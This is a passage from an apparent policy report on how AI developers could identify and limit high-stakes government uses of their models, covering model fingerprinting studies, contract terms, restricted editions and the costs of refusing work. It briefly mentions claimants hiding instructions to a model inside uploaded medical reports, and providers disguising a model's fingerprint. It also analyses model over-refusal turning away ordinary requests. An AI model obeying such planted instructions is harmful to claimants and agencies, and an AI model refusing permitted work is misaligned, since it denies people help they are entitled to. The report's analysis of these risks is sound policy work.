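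This search doesn't require any prompts, so it raises few privacy concerns and covers customers with zero data retention agreements. Fewer than 100 high-impact entries name an outside supplier, so a developer could check them all in an afternoon. The developer should also read the entries labelled "presumed high-impact but not", where the invented benefits tool would appear.

A match between a developer's customer list and a listed vendor shows only that a customer sells to an agency, and the product may run on a competitor's model. Blank vendor fields are a larger problem, followed by vendors that buy through resellers or cloud hosts and so never appear on the developer's list. No developer appears to have said publicly that it makes this comparison. It would be a sensible first step, since a customer could answer "does your tip-processing tool use our model?" in one email.

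### Testing which model answers

A tester can also identify a model from its behaviour. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced the first method for finding which model version an application uses. The method sends the application eight set questions and passes the answers to a classifier trained on the replies of known models.

A product built for one job may refuse to answer fixed test questions about anything else. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) generates questions in the product's own subject area. It puts the same questions to each candidate model, asks the candidates to continue the product's answer, and then asks follow-up questions about that answer. The candidate whose replies are closest to the product's is the likely match. In tests with 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, the first guess was right 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points better than the baseline method.

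Recent results vary a lot with the task. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) scored 98% from a few turns of ordinary conversation, but with only six candidates. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write and edit software, observing whether an agent checked its edits, how it recovered from a temporary failure, and what it did when its instructions contradicted the tests. The older method did badly when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it on the harder problem of tracing suspect models back to their parent models.

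| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Pick from 6 models after ordinary conversation | 98% right |
| Wang and colleagues | Pick from 24 models behind a coding agent | 91% to 99% right, depending on the agent software |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, with unlisted models added | About 80% balanced accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Pick from 27 models behind a service | 80.6% right; correct model in the top five 92.1% of the time |
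| *LLMmap*, retested in *Beyond QA Matching* | Match 22 suspect models to their parents | 5 ranked first; 11 in the top three |

The 80% figure is the most relevant to government products, because an outside tester won't have every model on the list. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on listed and unlisted models, so a coin toss would score 50%. Wang and colleagues also had to build separate reference data for each agent program, because the same model behaved differently inside each one. For Tallowfield's product, only Tallowfield could easily build that data.

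Limited access to the model is also a problem. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) separates active tests, in which the tester can question the model, from blind ones, in which the tester sees only the output. A claimant's lawyer who has only a one-page summary is limited to a blind test. Atkinson and O'Bryan, who looked for AI writing in public documents, say the most important improvement their method needs is the ability to reliably identify particular models.

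The benefits office is better placed because it can run any file through the tool. It may not need the model's name if it can find out whether the model has changed. White and colleagues built a second method that compares two conversations to estimate whether the same model and system prompt produced both. Its AUC, the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. On the public chatbots of five airlines, it was 0.93. Nobody appears to have tried the method on summaries, but an office could run the same 50 invented files every month and compare the results. The summaries would also show how often the tool leaves out a doctor's letter.

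Agencies buying language models through GSA seem to have the right to test them. Will reports that the clause now in force lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government".

A developer could test products that anyone can use, such as a public benefits chatbot, but would need the agency's help to test an internal tool. Such testing is one of the few checks that would work on open-weight models. A good match would move the developer from "unknown" to "probable" in the terms used for tracing. It wouldn't be proof, because a provider can deliberately tune one model to imitate another's fingerprint, as Wang and colleagues note.

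### Limiting a use

A developer that finds a high-stakes use doesn't have to stop it. Most of the available limits work better if the developer sets them as conditions before anyone depends on the product.

| Measure | Routes where it can work | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer verification | Direct sales and the developer's own API; cloud hosts only if the host does the checking | OpenAI's approval requirement for national security and intelligence work |
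| Approval of named uses | The same | Anthropic's tailored limits for government customers |
| Flow-down terms | Any route with an unbroken chain of contracts | GSA's clause, which runs from the agency towards its suppliers |
| Restricted edition | Products that the developer or host controls | Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions than the commercial version |
| Refusal by the model | Every route | Commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
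| Suspension | Direct sales and the developer's own API | Anthropic's removal of unauthorised resellers |

**Customer verification.** The developer asks who the customer is, checks the answer, and asks what the product will do. Asking at sign-up whether a public body will use the output in decisions about individuals would tell the developer most of what it needs to know. Tallowfield could answer that in a minute, while a classifier would need thousands of requests to guess. Some customers will lie, and many more will answer honestly but later win a government contract, so the developer would need to repeat the checks, perhaps at each renewal. Verification also covers only the account holder, so it would have failed with the resellers that Clio found.

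**Approval of named uses.** The contract lists the high-stakes uses the developer has accepted, with conditions. For the benefits office, a condition might be that examiners read the whole file and can justify the result without the summary, which is close to what the personnel office expects in federal hiring. Developers have to know something about disability claims to write a sensible condition, and few do. Approval also takes time, and a developer that required it for every use would mostly be reviewing harmless ones. Requiring it only for a short list of categories, such as benefits, detention and immigration status, would reduce the work.

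An approval rule could also conflict with the agency's contract. GSA's clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms, so Tallowfield might have to give the office a summary that the developer had forbidden it to make. Tallowfield and the developer would have to settle this before the sale.

**Flow-down terms.** A developer could require each intermediary to report its government customers and the kind of decision involved, pass the same duty to the next company, and allow an audit. GSA's clause shows that contractors can accept similar duties. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours. The contractor must also show that it complied, through flow-down terms, signed statements from subcontractors, and records of its checks on them.

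GSA's experience also shows where such chains can fail. Letson and colleagues noted that the June draft covered developers that might not be parties to the government's contract with its supplier. PSC (2026), a trade group for federal contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know who has downloaded their files. GSA then made the terms depend on whether a company handles government data. It also exempted fully open models, whose code and training data are public, from the rules on foreign control, but Will reports that it did not exempt models with only their weights published.

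A developer's version would fail for open-weight models for the same reason. For other models, the main resistance would come from integrators that don't want to give a possible competitor their client list. An outside auditor could hold the list and tell the developer only how many customers fall into each category. The report would need the agency's consent in some cases, since GSA's clause protects records that reveal how the government works. Tallowfield might avoid that problem by making a declaration before it has any government customers.

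**Restricted government editions.** A developer can build a limit into the product by offering an edition for casework that lists every document in a file and marks the ones the summary didn't use. An examiner who saw "letter from treating physician, not used" could then open the letter. This requires no monitoring and works under zero data retention. However, Tallowfield could hide the list to make its screen tidier, and agencies may prefer the general edition because it does more. Existing government editions mostly address security, so this would be a new kind of product.

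**Refusal by the model.** The model receives every request, so it could refuse high-stakes ones on any access route. An open-weight model could do this too, until somebody retrains it. But the base-rate problem does more harm here, because each false alarm turns away a person instead of adding a line to a reviewer's list. With the earlier numbers, the model would refuse 9,999 ordinary requests, perhaps including one from a claimant preparing an appeal, to stop 90 high-stakes ones. A short warning that the summary may omit documents does less harm when it is wrong, although examiners would soon stop noticing it.

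**Suspension.** Cutting off an account works immediately and needs the least cooperation, but it is also the bluntest measure. Anthropic doesn't suspend accounts automatically based on a Clio cluster. If a model runs on a cloud host, the developer would need the host to act, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model. Will reports that the government may also suspend use of a model at any time under GSA's clause, whereas the June draft had allowed a suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. Whichever side suspends a casework tool should give the office enough notice to go back to reading files.

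### The harm a limit can do

If the developer cut off Tallowfield, the benefits office would still have about 960 files a week to get through without summaries. If each file took an examiner an extra hour, the office would need 24 more full-time examiners to keep up. It wouldn't have them, so claimants would wait longer. Some people whose claims would have succeeded would be short of money while they waited, regardless of how good the summaries were.

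A limit can also prevent useful work from starting. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimates that its tool for toxic-exposure memos has saved about as much work as 26 people do in a year. That tool may not contain a general-purpose model, but a developer that refused all benefits work would block similar tools along with carelessly built ones. Human examiners also miss letters in four-hundred-page files, so a tool's error rate should be compared with theirs, which few agencies publish.

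If a developer limits high-stakes uses, Tallowfield could switch to another developer's model or install an open-weight one. Whether the limit still does some good depends on how many customers switch and what they switch to.

Suppose, again with invented rates, that a missing document affects 2% of decisions at ten benefits offices. A developer then requires examiners to read the whole file. The rate falls to 0.5% in the offices that accept the rule and rises to 4% in those that switch to a cheaper model without it. If a share s of the offices switches, the average rate is 0.5(1 − s) + 4s, which equals the original 2% when s is about 43%. The rule therefore lowers the average to 1.9% if four offices switch and raises it to 2.25% if five do. If the substitute were as good as the original model, the rule would help as long as any office stayed.

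This favours limits that customers will accept. Few offices would switch vendors to avoid providing a list of unused documents, which takes almost no effort, but a ban on benefits work would drive them all away. It also favours common terms among the large developers, because an office gains little from switching if the next contract has the same condition. Common terms wouldn't cover open-weight models, and a developer can't see what customers do once they move to one.

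The risk that users will switch to another model is a weaker reason for a developer not to act on what it already knows. Publishing how often a model omits documents, or telling Tallowfield that its product seems to need human review, does not cause anyone to switch.

### A model field and a lasting identifier

The government could do the easiest part itself by naming the underlying model in every inventory entry and giving each entry a permanent identifier. Developers could then find many uses by searching a spreadsheet for their models' names, and they would need to look at fewer people's data.

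| Proposed field | What the agency would enter | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identifier | A code that stays the same when the tool's name, bureau or label changes, and that the contract and privacy notices repeat | A claimant's lawyer, who could find all the documents in one search |
| Developer | Each company whose general-purpose model the tool uses | The developer, which could contact the vendor |
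| Model | The name and version of each model that the vendor may use | The office, which would know whether its old tests still apply |
| Date and source | When the agency last checked, and whether the answer came from the vendor, the contract or a test | Anyone judging whether the answer is out of date |
| Reason for no answer | No general-purpose model, vendor won't say, agency hasn't asked, or withheld by law | The contracting officer, who would know what to ask for |

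The last row adapts a recommendation from Das and colleagues that public files distinguish between a blank answer, a pending update, a question that no longer applies, and an answer protected by law. They also ask that old answers stay visible after an agency revises them. For tracing, that would matter as much as the model's name, because a claimant who was denied needs the answer that was true at the time of the denial.

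Some officials will object that naming the model helps attackers, since an attack that works on one model often fails on another. Li and colleagues list reduced exposure to such attacks among the reasons providers keep their models secret. They also point out that secrecy is weak protection when an attacker can identify the model by questioning it. That applies more to a public chatbot than to the benefits tool, which outsiders can't question. A dishonest claimant could still hide instructions to the model in an uploaded medical report, and these would be easier to write if the claimant knew which model would process it.

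The risk calls for some flexibility. An agency could publish the developer's name and withhold the model version, or publish the version only after replacing it. An attacker who knew only that a tool ran on one of three large developers' models would learn very little. Existing rules let agencies withhold sensitive law-enforcement details, but those exceptions need monitoring because some entries already omit the vendor under them.

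The objection that models change too often is partly right, because an annual inventory can't follow weekly changes. Li and colleagues cite flexible upgrades as another reason for secrecy. But Wang and colleagues treat a supplier's claim as a set of permitted models, and an agency could likewise use the field to list every model the vendor may use, updating the list when it changes. The agency could then check the entry with a test, which might support it, contradict it or be inconclusive. A contradiction would be a good reason to call Tallowfield.

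Developers may also object, less openly, because they want their models to be hard to find. A field naming the model would have sped up the government's search for Claude, and a company that expects to fall out with a future administration may prefer to avoid such a search. Hiding the name would protect the company's revenue but disadvantage the people whose cases its model helps to decide.

Of the objections, workload is the easiest to estimate. At 20 minutes for each of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 inventory, the new fields would take about 1,200 hours across the government, or an average of about 21 hours for each of the 56 agencies. Many entries describe older kinds of machine learning and would need only a "no". Most agencies already give their entries an ID, so to make the identifier lasting, OMB would mainly need to stop them from deleting or reusing it. Getting answers from vendors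 would take longer, but agencies buying language models must already ask for documents that often name the model. If a vendor refused to answer, the agency would enter "vendor won't say", and the contracting officer could raise the refusal before renewing the contract.
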